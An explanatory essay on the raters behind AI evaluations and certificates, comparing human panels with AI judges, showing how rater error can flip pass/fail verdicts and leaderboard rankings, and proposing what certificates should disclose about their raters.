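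Calderon and colleagues offer variations of the test for some of these problems, which compare the AI with a single expert, account for differences in rater quality, or give more weight to minority opinions on subjective questions. But the evaluator must first decide who counts as an expert or whose minority opinion matters, just as when hiring human raters.

Experiments comparing AI judges with specialists have had mixed results. Calderon and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that AI judges may struggle with work that requires specialist knowledge or a deep understanding of context. In Almaghout and colleagues' translation study, four AI judges gave high marks to text in the wrong variety of Arabic, while human raters gave it zero. But in the study that screened crowdworkers to evaluate article summaries, GPT-4's scores matched the experts' much more closely than the crowd's did.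 A model may therefore replace experts much better than a crowd does on one task, but miss an obvious fault on another. To find out how well a model judges a particular task, an evaluator needs experts, or native speakers in the Arabic case, to rate some of the material.

Hidden AI use by raters can make this check overstate how closely an AI judge matches people. Suppose the judge agrees with people's own judgements 70% of the time, but raters copied 30% of the supposedly human labels from the same model. If the model gives raters the same verdicts as it gives the evaluator, measured agreement will be 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 100% = 79%. Labels used to check an AI judge therefore warrant stricter supervision than ordinary ratings, which is practical because the test needs only 50 to 100 items.

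Human raters and AI judges can also share the work. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that people first classify a small random sample and use their disagreements to improve the rules. Several models then apply the rules to more texts, and people review the ones on which the models disagree. Once clearer rules no longer settle the remaining cases, the models can label the whole collection. The researchers would treat the texts that are still ambiguous as unresolved, and report a range:

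lowest possible share = clear "yes" texts / all texts

highest possible share = (clear "yes" texts + ambiguous texts) / all texts

Applying this to safety ratings avoids the misleading result an evaluator gets by dropping disputed answers. If 100 of 1,000 answers are ambiguous and 864 of the other 900 are safe, the evaluator would report that between 86.4% and 96.4% are safe, instead of dropping the ambiguous answers and reporting 96%. An official who requires 95% would then know that the chatbot might not have met the standard.

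To estimate how many texts are ambiguous without reading them all, the researchers count the texts on which the models disagree, then correct that count by having people check a random sample. For example, the models might flag 80 of 1,000 answers as ambiguous. If people read a random 100 and find three ambiguous answers that weren't flagged and one clear answer that was, the models' count is too low by about two per 100. The corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 80 + 20 = 100.

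The random sample also offers some protection against errors on which all the models agree. Suppose the models agree on 900 of the 1,000 answers but are wrong about 18 of them. People who review only the disputed answers will never see those 18. If they also read 100 of the undisputed answers at random, they should find about two of the errors, though there is roughly a one-in-eight chance they will find none. This assumes they can recognise the errors, so if the errors could include dangerous doses, at least one reviewer should be a pharmacist.

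## When a change of raters changes the result

Two groups of raters can disagree about hundreds of answers and still lead an evaluator to the same conclusion. The effect of their disagreement depends on whether the evaluator wants to know which system is best, how good one system is, or whether it meets a standard. For instance, raters who score every system half a point too high don't change the ranking, but they can make a system pass when it should fail.

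### Search engines and their judges

Search-engine researchers have studied this problem for decades. They pay people to judge whether documents are relevant to a query, then score each search system by how well it puts the relevant ones near the top. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three grades of judge. "Gold" judges were experts in the search task who had written the topics, "silver" judges were experts who hadn't written them, and "bronze" judges were neither experts nor topic writers. The groups agreed poorly about which documents were relevant, but switching between them produced only small, consistent changes in the systems' scores and rankings.

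Two versions of the abstract differ on whether bronze judges are good enough. In the version on Microsoft's website, they "may not be able to substitute" for experts, because the systems' relative performance changes. In the version listed by the US standards agency NIST, under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), they "may be able to substitute", with some caution. In both, the differences are small and gold judges are preferred, so the versions mainly differ on how much a small change in ranking matters. It would matter to a company choosing between two nearly equal search engines, but hardly at all to one that only wants to discard the worst.

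Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated this kind of test with modern systems. Eight academics who study search rejudged documents for 43 queries from a 2019 contest, two to a query, on a four-point scale. Their agreement with the original judges was very low, with Cohen's kappas of 0.11 to 0.19. The rankings still matched well. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, averaged 0.88:

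tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 0.88 means about 94% of the pairs of systems stayed in the same order. For an earlier question-answering contest, NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives a tau of about 0.96 (about 98% of pairs in the same order) between rankings based on one judge and rankings based on adjudicated verdicts.

Rankings can survive so much disagreement because differences in judges' opinions about individual documents tend to average out over many queries, and a strict judge lowers every system's score. Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous queries and unfamiliar topics. In a pilot, Parry's judges couldn't tell whether "dog day afternoon meaning" referred to the phrase or the film, and those from outside the United States generally found American topics difficult.

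The scores themselves were less stable and generally fell under the new judgements. Parry and colleagues also ranked documents by the new judges' grades and scored those rankings against the original judgements, as they would for a search system. The new judges scored about 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the best systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored 0.95 would therefore match the original judges' opinions much better than other qualified people do, perhaps only because its developers had tuned it to those opinions.

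Systems based on large language models, or trained to imitate them, moved most in the rankings. Some that used GPT-4o fell significantly in one configuration, probably because the model is sensitive to the order of the documents it receives. The overall ranking was stable, but the choice of judges mattered more for some of the newest systems.

### A leaderboard that two votes can change

The top of a ranking can be much less stable than the rest. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model *i* beats model *j* depends on the difference between their scores, θ:

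chance that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. This confirmed every reversal they report, but a smaller set of votes might sometimes have been enough.

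| Leaderboard | Who judged | Comparisons | Removed to change the leader | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena | Website visitors | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes, a version of GPT-4 ranked second lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one vote and 45th in the other. The Bradley–Terry model gives surprising results more influence. If the scores give a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down almost twice as hard as a loss to an equally rated model (0.95 against 0.5). The two voters may have been careless or just had unusual tastes.

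Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Huang and colleagues' result shows that the top two models were practically tied, so a slightly different group of visitors could have reversed their order. They also cite a case study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Careless raters can therefore change the order of closely matched models, even if the best models stay well ahead of the worst.

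Huang and colleagues say MT-bench is probably more stable than Chatbot Arena because it uses expert raters and carefully designed questions. Their figures suggest that the experts explain only a small part of the difference. With AI judges on both leaderboards, changing the leader still required dropping a share of comparisons about 93 times larger on MT-bench than on Chatbot Arena. Replacing MT-bench's AI judge with experts raised its share only from 1.7% to 2.7%. MT-bench also compares just six models, on 80 questions meant to separate them, and a model with a large lead is hard to displace whoever does the judging.

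### Models trained on the labels

Raters' work can also affect a result indirectly, when developers use it to train a model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from crowdworkers, students, an AI model and an expert on the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews, then measured how well other programs learned from each set of labels. This design makes the study unusually useful, but it is only indirect evidence about rating chatbots because the sentences are not AI outputs.

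In the easier task, labellers chose a topic, such as food or service, and said whether the reviewer was positive or negative about it. The source of the labels hardly affected the programs' scores. For each of the four programs, the scores from the best and worst sets of labels differed by at most 1.6 points out of 100.

The harder task also required labellers to mark the exact words that named the topic, and here the source mattered much more:

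| Program | Crowdworkers | Students | AI model | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 52.8 | 57.3 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| MvP | 51.3 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma, shown 50 examples | 58.6 | 62.3 | 65.6 | 63.4 |
| Llama, given further training | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |

A developer would have picked Llama with any of the four sets of labels. But MvP came last with the crowd's labels and second with the expert's, so a choice among the other three programs could have depended on whose labels the developer used.

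The crowdworkers often marked phrases that were too long, or split one phrase into several. More practice might have fixed this, since most of the crowdworkers and students had little or no experience of labelling. The "expert" was one doctoral student who had helped curate the original dataset and revised its existing labels, changing or removing about 7% of them. Two other people with experience of this kind of work wrote the reference labels for the test. Some of the expert's advantage may therefore come from following the same conventions as these two about where a phrase begins and ends.

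Agreement was a poor guide to how useful the labels were for training. In the easier task, two students misread the instructions and labelled every topic that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral". This lowered the students' average agreement to 63 out of 100, compared with 79 for the crowdworkers, yet programs trained on the two groups' labels did about equally well. Three students labelled each sentence, so a majority vote could overrule one who had misunderstood. When the AI model labelled the same sentences repeatedly, its agreement score was 97, but its labels were no better for training.

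### Passing and failing the same chatbot

A certificate usually has a pass mark, and the raters' error rates can determine whether a chatbot passes. Suppose 8% of a chatbot's answers are defective and the certificate allows at most 5%. A careful panel catches 90% of the defective answers, and a lax panel catches 50%. Each panel wrongly flags 1% of the sound answers.

| | Careful panel | Lax panel |
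|---|---|---|
| Defective answers flagged | 8% × 90% = 7.2% | 8% × 50% = 4.0% |
| Sound answers flagged | 92% × 1% = 0.9% | 92% × 1% = 0.9% |
| Reported defect rate | 8.1% | 4.9% |
| Verdict | Fail | Pass |

Having the lax panel rate more answers would only give the evaluator a more precise estimate of 4.9%. But an evaluator who knows how often the panel errs can correct the result. Sensitivity is the share of defective answers that raters flag, and specificity is the share of sound answers that they pass, which is 99% for both panels. The reported rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

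observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the careful panel, the corrected rate is (0.0812 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0712 / 0.89 = 0.08. For the lax panel, it is (0.0492 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0392 / 0.49 = 0.08. Both panels now give the true rate of 8%, so the chatbot fails with either one.

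In principle, an evaluator can use mediocre raters to certify a system, but only if the evaluator knows the raters' sensitivity and specificity on this kind of material. Measuring these requires a sample of answers that better-qualified people have already checked.

Small errors in specificity can reverse the verdict. If the lax panel flags 3% of sound answers instead of 1%, its reported rate of 4.9% corresponds to a true rate of 4.1%, and the chatbot should pass. Because most answers are sound, even a low false-alarm rate can account for a large part of the reported rate. To distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 3%, an evaluator needs several hundred answers known to be sound.

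Sensitivity is hard to measure for a different reason. Evaluators often test raters with planted errors, which may be easier to spot than the chatbot's own. If the lax panel catches 80% of planted errors but only 50% of real ones, an evaluator who uses the 80% figure will get a corrected rate of 4.96% and pass the chatbot.

Even when the correction uses the right error rates, less accurate raters give a less precise estimate. If each panel judges 1,000 answers, the 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 6.1% to 9.9% with the careful panel and from 5.3% to 10.7% with the lax one. The interval grows without limit as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1. At exactly 1, raters flag sound and defective answers equally often, so no formula can recover the true rate from their judgments.

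The correction also requires each answer to be either defective or sound, so it doesn't apply where people legitimately disagree, for example about whether a reply is humiliating.

### More answers or more raters

An evaluator with money for 1,000 ratings could have 1,000 answers rated once each, or 50 answers rated by 20 people each. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, used simulations to find out which works better. Pandita and colleagues note that the common practice of collecting three to five ratings per item comes from research on training data, not evaluation, including Snow and colleagues' 2008 experiments.

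The researchers fitted their simulation to real rating datasets, including DICES and D3CODE. Model A's simulated responses followed the same distribution as the human ratings, while model B's had random noise mixed in. Model A was therefore better by design, and the researchers looked for the smallest number of ratings that could reliably show it. They tried totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 raters per item.

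The answer depended mostly on how they measured success. One measure was how often a model's most common response matched the raters' most common response. Another, total variation, was how closely the model reproduced the whole spread of human responses. An answer that 5% of raters find offensive and one that 45% find offensive have the same majority verdict, so only the second measure distinguishes them. With 30% noise in model B, the best results were:

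| Collection | Matching the majority | Matching the spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3CODE | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Pandita and colleagues conclude that measuring the spread of opinion generally requires more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026) say in a Google blog post, *Building better AI benchmarks*, that one, three or five raters are often too few. That advice is right for measuring the spread of opinion, but one or two raters per item were usually best for matching the majority. One exception was a set of job-related tweets with 12 possible labels, where 100 raters per item worked best even for matching the majority.

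The figures in the table aren't a practical guide to designing an evaluation. At 80 raters per item, 500 ratings cover only about six conversations. That may be enough to detect a difference between two simulated models, but it is too few to certify a chatbot, because it leaves out most of the subjects that people ask about. The figures also come from significance tests. When the researchers instead looked for the narrowest confidence interval around the same measure, five to seven raters per item worked best for these three collections. They couldn't afford to collect new ratings to check any of these results.

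Related simulations differ on whether to use more raters per item or more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for rater habits that carry over from one item to the next. On one measure, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for DICES and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings were more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two. If the only goal is to rank systems, more items are therefore usually a better use of the budget than more ratings per item.

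### Close results and hidden errors

Changing the raters is unlikely to change the order of two systems if each panel is equally good at spotting both systems' errors. Suppose one chatbot has a true defect rate of 8% and another 4%. The careful panel described above would report 8.1% and 4.6%, and the lax panel 4.9% and 3.0%. Both panels rank the better chatbot first, but the lax panel sees a smaller gap, so the evaluator needs more ratings to be confident that the gap is real.

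Lax raters can reverse the ranking of two systems if one system's errors are harder to see. Suppose a fluent chatbot has a defect rate of 8% and a clumsy one has a rate of 6%. The raters catch half of the fluent chatbot's errors but 90% of the clumsy one's, because those answers are garbled. They also wrongly flag 1% of each chatbot's good answers. They therefore report defect rates of 4.9% for the fluent chatbot and 6.3% for the clumsy one, which makes the worse system look better. Something similar may have happened when Freitag and colleagues' crowd raters ranked a machine translation first.

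When systems are judged against a pass mark, the choice of raters matters only for systems within a certain range. If the limit is 5%, the careful panel will fail any chatbot with a true defect rate above about 4.5%, and the lax panel will fail any above about 8.2%. Apart from sampling error, both panels will pass a chatbot at 2% and fail one at 15%, but the careful panel will fail a chatbot between 4.5% and 8.2% that the lax panel will pass.

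That range is wider for errors that take specialised knowledge to notice. If laypeople caught only a quarter of the dangerous drug doses in a chatbot's answers, they would pass the chatbot even if its true defect rate were as high as 16.7%. Laypeople and experts would give the same verdict on almost every chatbot when checking for garbled sentences, because nearly everyone notices those.

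## What a certificate should disclose about its raters

An official deciding whether to buy a chatbot can't repeat the ratings behind its certificate, because the answers may be confidential and hiring a new panel could cost as much as the original evaluation. The official has to rely on facts about the raters instead of evidence about the ratings, which is why some people claim that a certificate is only as credible as the way its raters were recruited.

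PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* argues that certification under AIUC-1, a new standard, depends on finding credentialed experts, because judging whether a clinical AI's recommendation is dangerous takes someone who understands clinical reasoning. The company sells access to such experts, but its example is sound, since a rater can't flag a dose she doesn't know is dangerous.

Suppose one certificate for a medical chatbot states that licensed physicians reviewed every answer, and another states that the raters flagged 90% of answers with known dangerous errors and 1% of sound answers. The first describes who rated the answers, but not how accurately. The physicians probably knew the medicine, but they may have had only two minutes per answer or pasted the answers into a chatbot. The second gives measured error rates, which an official can use to correct the reported score, and it would be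 informative even if none of the raters had a degree. A statement that all raters had degrees is weaker than either, because a general degree predicts rating quality poorly.

How raters were recruited matters most when the evaluator can't measure their accuracy, either because nobody has written an answer key or because the raters' own reactions are the standard, as when they judge whether a remark is insulting. In other cases, the evaluator could have tested the raters instead of relying on facts about their recruitment.

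### Who graded EuroSafeAI's models

EuroSafeAI, which gave GLM-5 its C, describes itself in *Multi-Agent AI Safety for Democracy* as a nonprofit research organisation led by Professor Zhijing Jin. Its certificate for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick shows a B, with 78 points out of 100. The certificate also shows scores of 67.6 for human rights, 89 for resisting sociopolitical harm, 92.15 for resisting historical revisionism and 63 for anti-authoritarian alignment. It does not list any raters, human or AI, or any agreement figures or funders. *Research Output* (2026), EuroSafeAI's online index of models, refers readers to a set of research papers for its methods.

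AI judges did most of the grading in at least two of those papers. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Samway, Takagi and colleagues gave models scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as free movement during a natural disaster. GPT-4.1 then graded the models' written answers from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). GPT-4.1 had also written the scenarios and was one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language models favour their own outputs.

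Two graduate students in machine learning graded 100 of the answers. They gave the same grade to 56% and were within one point on 95%, with a kappa of 0.43. GPT-4.1's grade was two or more points away from either person's on only four answers. This is decent evidence that it made few large errors, but coming within a point is easy on a five-point scale. A judge that always gave a 3 would be within a point on every answer that deserved a 2, 3 or 4.

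The history score has a similar basis. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026), three AI judges decided by majority vote whether a model's account of a contested event was closer to the mainstream version or a revisionist one. Five people checked 30 responses, and the AI majority matched the human majority 86.2% of the time. With so few responses, the true figure could plausibly be between about 70% and 95%.

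Ortu and colleagues argue that the AI judges were at least as consistent as people. On a chance-corrected measure, agreement was 0.72 between the AI majority and the human majority, and 0.56 among the individual people. This comparison gives the AI judges an advantage, because a majority of several raters is steadier than any one of them. Ortu and colleagues also refer to "human experts", though they later acknowledge that no professional historians took part.

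The three judges differed in strictness. They judged 8%, 17% and 28% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers to neutral questions to be non-factual. If EuroSafeAI scored a model by the share of its answers that were factual, GPT-4.1 mini would get an A from the first two judges, with scores of 92 and 83, and a B from the third, with a score of 72. The judges ranked the five tested models in nearly the same order, so the choice of judge affects a grade much more than a ranking.

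AI judges therefore probably graded the models on EuroSafeAI's index too, although neither the index nor the certificates confirm which judges were used. According to EuroSafeAI's *Democracy Defense* page, safety and political experts verified the prompts in a benchmark of socially harmful requests. That check is useful, but it doesn't involve grading the models' answers, and a reader could easily confuse the two.

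A more basic problem is that some of the scores are inconsistent. On the certificate for DeepSeek V3.2, EuroSafeAI gives the history score as "undefined" and the total as "NaN / 100" (NaN means "not a number"), and rates the model "Poor". On the index, the same model has a B and 73 points. EuroSafeAI describes the total as an equal weighting of four scores, but for all 17 models on the index it matches the average of the three scores shown, without history. Llama 4 Maverick's 78 includes history, so it looks better than GPT-5.5's 76, although GPT-5.5 leads by 76 to 73 on the three scores they share.

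EuroSafeAI labels all of this as preliminary. But if it had reported with each score who or what judged the answers and how many they judged, the missing history results would have been hard to overlook.

### AIUC-1 and Forum AI

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as issuing refunds. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. Cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The auditors collect evidence and write reports, and the company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor.

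That company also pays AIUC, which makes its money when AI companies buy audits or insurance, according to Why You Should Join, a promotional newsletter about start-ups. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents failed, because they sell the insurance. That could counter the incentive to be lenient, but how strongly depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, and the newsletter describes policies issued by partner insurers.

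It is less clear who judges the agents' answers. In LatticeFlow AI's wording, companies must appoint "qualified third parties" to test for harmful outputs, including high-risk advice and bias, at least every three months. PowerToFly takes this to mean people with credentials in the agent's field. Another company might consider experienced security testers qualified, but these testers could miss bad legal advice that a solicitor would catch. Zeltser recommends looking closely at the tests behind the safety and society requirements, because those requirements depend on judgement and a company may be able to satisfy them with documents alone.

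AIUC-1's backers cite how many security leaders helped develop it. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, puts the number at over 60, Harvey's *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal* at over 200, and Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, at over 250. The group has presumably grown, but its members helped write the rules and didn't rate the answers. PowerToFly reports that Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, passed more than 3,000 evaluations. A lawyer who spent five minutes on each would need 250 hours, so an AI judge may well have rated many of the answers. A law firm relying on the certificate would want to know how many answers a lawyer read.

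Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems for political bias, argues for outside certification in *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework*. It wants assessors "with no financial stake in the outcome" to test models on thousands of questions about contested topics and grade them with "expert-guided rubrics". The essay doesn't identify the experts or explain who would pay the assessors. If AI companies paid, the assessors would have some stake in keeping those companies happy.

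The experts who guide a rubric may also not be the people who apply it. A political scientist could write the criteria and leave the grading to crowdworkers or an AI judge. That might work well, but a certificate that mentioned only the political scientist would be misleading. For political bias, the official should also ask about the raters' own politics. If most of them lean the same way, they may all rate an answer that shares their lean as neutral, and their agreement would hide the bias.

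### Rules for raters in other fields

Some fields that have relied on human judgement for longer than AI evaluation have written rules about who may judge. ITU-T P.808, a recommendation from the International Telecommunication Union, covers crowdsourced tests of speech quality, such as the clarity of a phone call. It doesn't require listeners to have a degree. They first do a qualification task, which can check their hearing, language and equipment, and then a training task. The rating tasks contain hidden questions with known answers to catch people who aren't listening. An audio engineer's training could be a drawback, because the test is meant to show how a call sounds to ordinary callers.

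ISO 8586 is an international standard for choosing and training people who assess food and other products by taste, smell and other senses. It also relies on tested performance. Candidates take sensory tests, such as picking the odd sample out of three, and the panel leader continues to monitor those who are selected. In this field, an expert assessor has demonstrated sensitivity and can give consistent, repeatable judgements after considerable training, which a diploma in food science doesn't establish.

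The US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers of software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans to report both the credentials and the performance of the clinicians who test it. In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same kinds of scans with and without the software. Under the agency's guidance, the manufacturer should choose readers who represent the software's intended users and describe their qualifications and experience. The study measures the readers' accuracy against a reference standard, such as biopsy results.

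These readers are only a partial parallel, because the FDA wants to know how well they work with the software, while an AI rater is only a measuring instrument. A closer parallel is the panel of specialists who decide what a scan shows when there is no biopsy. For these panels, the FDA relies more on credentials, and asks for the number of specialists, their qualifications and how the manufacturer combined their judgements. All three sets of rules test people when their answers can be checked, and give credentials more weight when the raters themselves have to supply the correct answers.

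### Competence and independence of outside evaluators

Rules for AI evaluation have so far focused on the organisations that run evaluations. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), for example, is a standard for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. But a well-run certification body can still hire raters who don't know the subject.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, goes further. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to bring in independent outside evaluators with expertise in the risk being assessed and technical experience of testing models. They are exempt if, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched and can't find anyone qualified. The code doesn't set a minimum accuracy for individual raters.

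The chapter's scope is also narrow. As ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, it applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could do large-scale harm. A city that buys a benefits chatbot built on one of these models would learn little from the chapter about who rated the chatbot's answers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules for auditors of leading AI companies. Auditors should have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, or bring in partners with the expertise they lack. Auditors would also have to disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Two of the paper's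 many authors work for AIUC, whose standard lets companies choose their auditors, but listed authors don't necessarily endorse every recommendation.

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't establish trust, because many details about AI systems are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. That is a good reason to give auditors private access to a company's code, but not to withhold facts about raters, whose qualifications and error rates reveal nothing about how a model works.

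*Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, warns that strict credentials could artificially limit the supply of evaluators. It suggests that transparency about an audit's methods and goals may be the most important check on its quality. This supports giving priority to disclosing how well raters performed over requiring particular degrees. A small charity that knows its city's benefits system well could then compete with a large audit firm by publishing better results on control items.

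### How little evaluators report

Academic researchers, who are supposed to explain their methods, often leave out basic facts about their raters. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* examined 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long AI-written texts, such as summaries, stories and dialogues. Its coders looked for 20 facts about each evaluation and gave credit for any information at all, however thin. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* gives these rates for some of them:

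| Information about the evaluation | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Number of samples rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Anything about the raters' background | 71% |
| Guidelines given to raters | about 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | about 30% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Any procedure for ensuring the quality of ratings | 22% |

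The median paper reported seven of the 20 facts. Five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20. Some of the facts don't apply to every study, but the researchers would expect most studies to report 15 or 16.

Of the papers that gave any background on their raters, 48% mentioned education and only 9% mentioned country. Half described their raters as domain experts, based on the authors' own judgement, and 13% used their own authors as raters. Reporting was not noticeably better when researchers used human ratings to check an AI judge, even though errors in those ratings can affect every later score the judge gives.

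*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare Settings* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 76 studies in which people judged AI-written health answers. Most of the clinical studies used only clinicians, who typically scored answers on a numerical scale. Public health studies more often used mixed panels and rubrics, and gave more weight to whether people could understand and act on the advice. These differences are sensible, but Yang and colleagues found that the lack of standard measures makes it hard to compare studies. For example, a score of 4 out of 5 from three cardiologists may not measure the same thing as a 4 from a mixed panel.

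Commercial evaluators might disclose more about their raters than research papers do, but Tallam, in the Hindustan Times, advises buyers to assume they disclose less. That's a guess, though neither EuroSafeAI's certificates nor Forum AI's essay gives much reason to doubt it.

### What to disclose

An evaluator doesn't need to name its raters or publish its control items, which would be useless once developers had seen them. The following would give a reader most of what matters:

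- How the evaluator recruited the raters, including the platform or firm and where they live. Mechanical Turk respondents failed tests for AI use far more often than Prolific's did.
- Qualifications that are relevant to the material, and how the evaluator checked them. Highly educated people did little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions outside their own fields.
- Accuracy on control items, as counts, with known errors and sound answers listed separately. Zhang's screened crowdworkers agreed with one another fairly well, but their scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. Counts matter because catching 18 of 20 errors is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 70% to 97%, while catching 180 of 200 narrows it to between 85% and 93%.
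- Agreement before any discussion or filtering, corrected for chance. HelpSteer2's kappa rose partly because NVIDIA discarded ratings and answers on which people disagreed.
- The number of raters per answer, and how the evaluator combined their verdicts. In the DICES data, a majority vote could have overruled every Black rater on the panel.
- The rubric, any changes to it and the time raters had. In Nakamura's study, crowdworkers and doctoral students both agreed more when they had clearer rules.
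- Any use of AI, including suggestions shown to raters, and the checks against hidden use. Tallam describes an experiment in which crowdworkers who saw an AI's suggested labels became more confident and moved towards its choices, but worked no faster. The same model then scored higher when researchers tested it against those labels.
- Pay per hour, worked out from the time raters actually spent. The evidence here is weaker than for the other items, though Litman linked low pay to less time spent on answers.
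- Who paid for the evaluation, who chose the evaluator and whether the developer could have stopped publication. The credit-rating agencies show what can happen when the rated company is also the customer.

A certificate should also disclose any use of AI before the rating begins. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* concerns tests in which a model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. As the title reports, these tests become easier for models when an AI replaces the people who check the items. One possible reason is that the AI discards good items that it gets wrong, which similar models would also get wrong.

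The whole disclosure can be short. For a city's benefits chatbot, it might read:

> Twelve benefits advisers from two local charities judged 1,000 answers to residents' questions in March, three advisers to each answer. We confirmed their employment and paid them £24 an hour. They passed 960 answers by majority vote. On hidden control items, the majority caught 180 of 200 known errors and wrongly failed 4 of 400 sound answers. Agreement between advisers (alpha) was 0.62 before discussion, and we discarded no answers. The advisers worked in our office without phones or AI tools, had no time limit and took a median of six minutes per answer. The rubric is attached. The city chose us and paid for the evaluation, and the developer could not block publication.

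The official can use the control items to correct the 4% failure rate and estimate that about 3.4% of answers are defective. She also knows to ask whether the planted errors were as hard to spot as the chatbot's own.

She still has to trust that the figures are accurate. Researchers usually fill in reporting checklists themselves, and *Illusions of the Gold Standard* notes that reviewers rarely verify them. Even the paper's model paragraph, which describes how its own coders worked, doesn't match its methods section. The paragraph gives kappas of 0.54 for yes-or-no questions and 0.25 to 0.3 for multiple-choice ones, while the methods section gives 0.51 and 0.46 to 0.52. The mismatch may just be left over from an earlier draft, but an auditor with access to the original ratings could have caught it in a few minutes.
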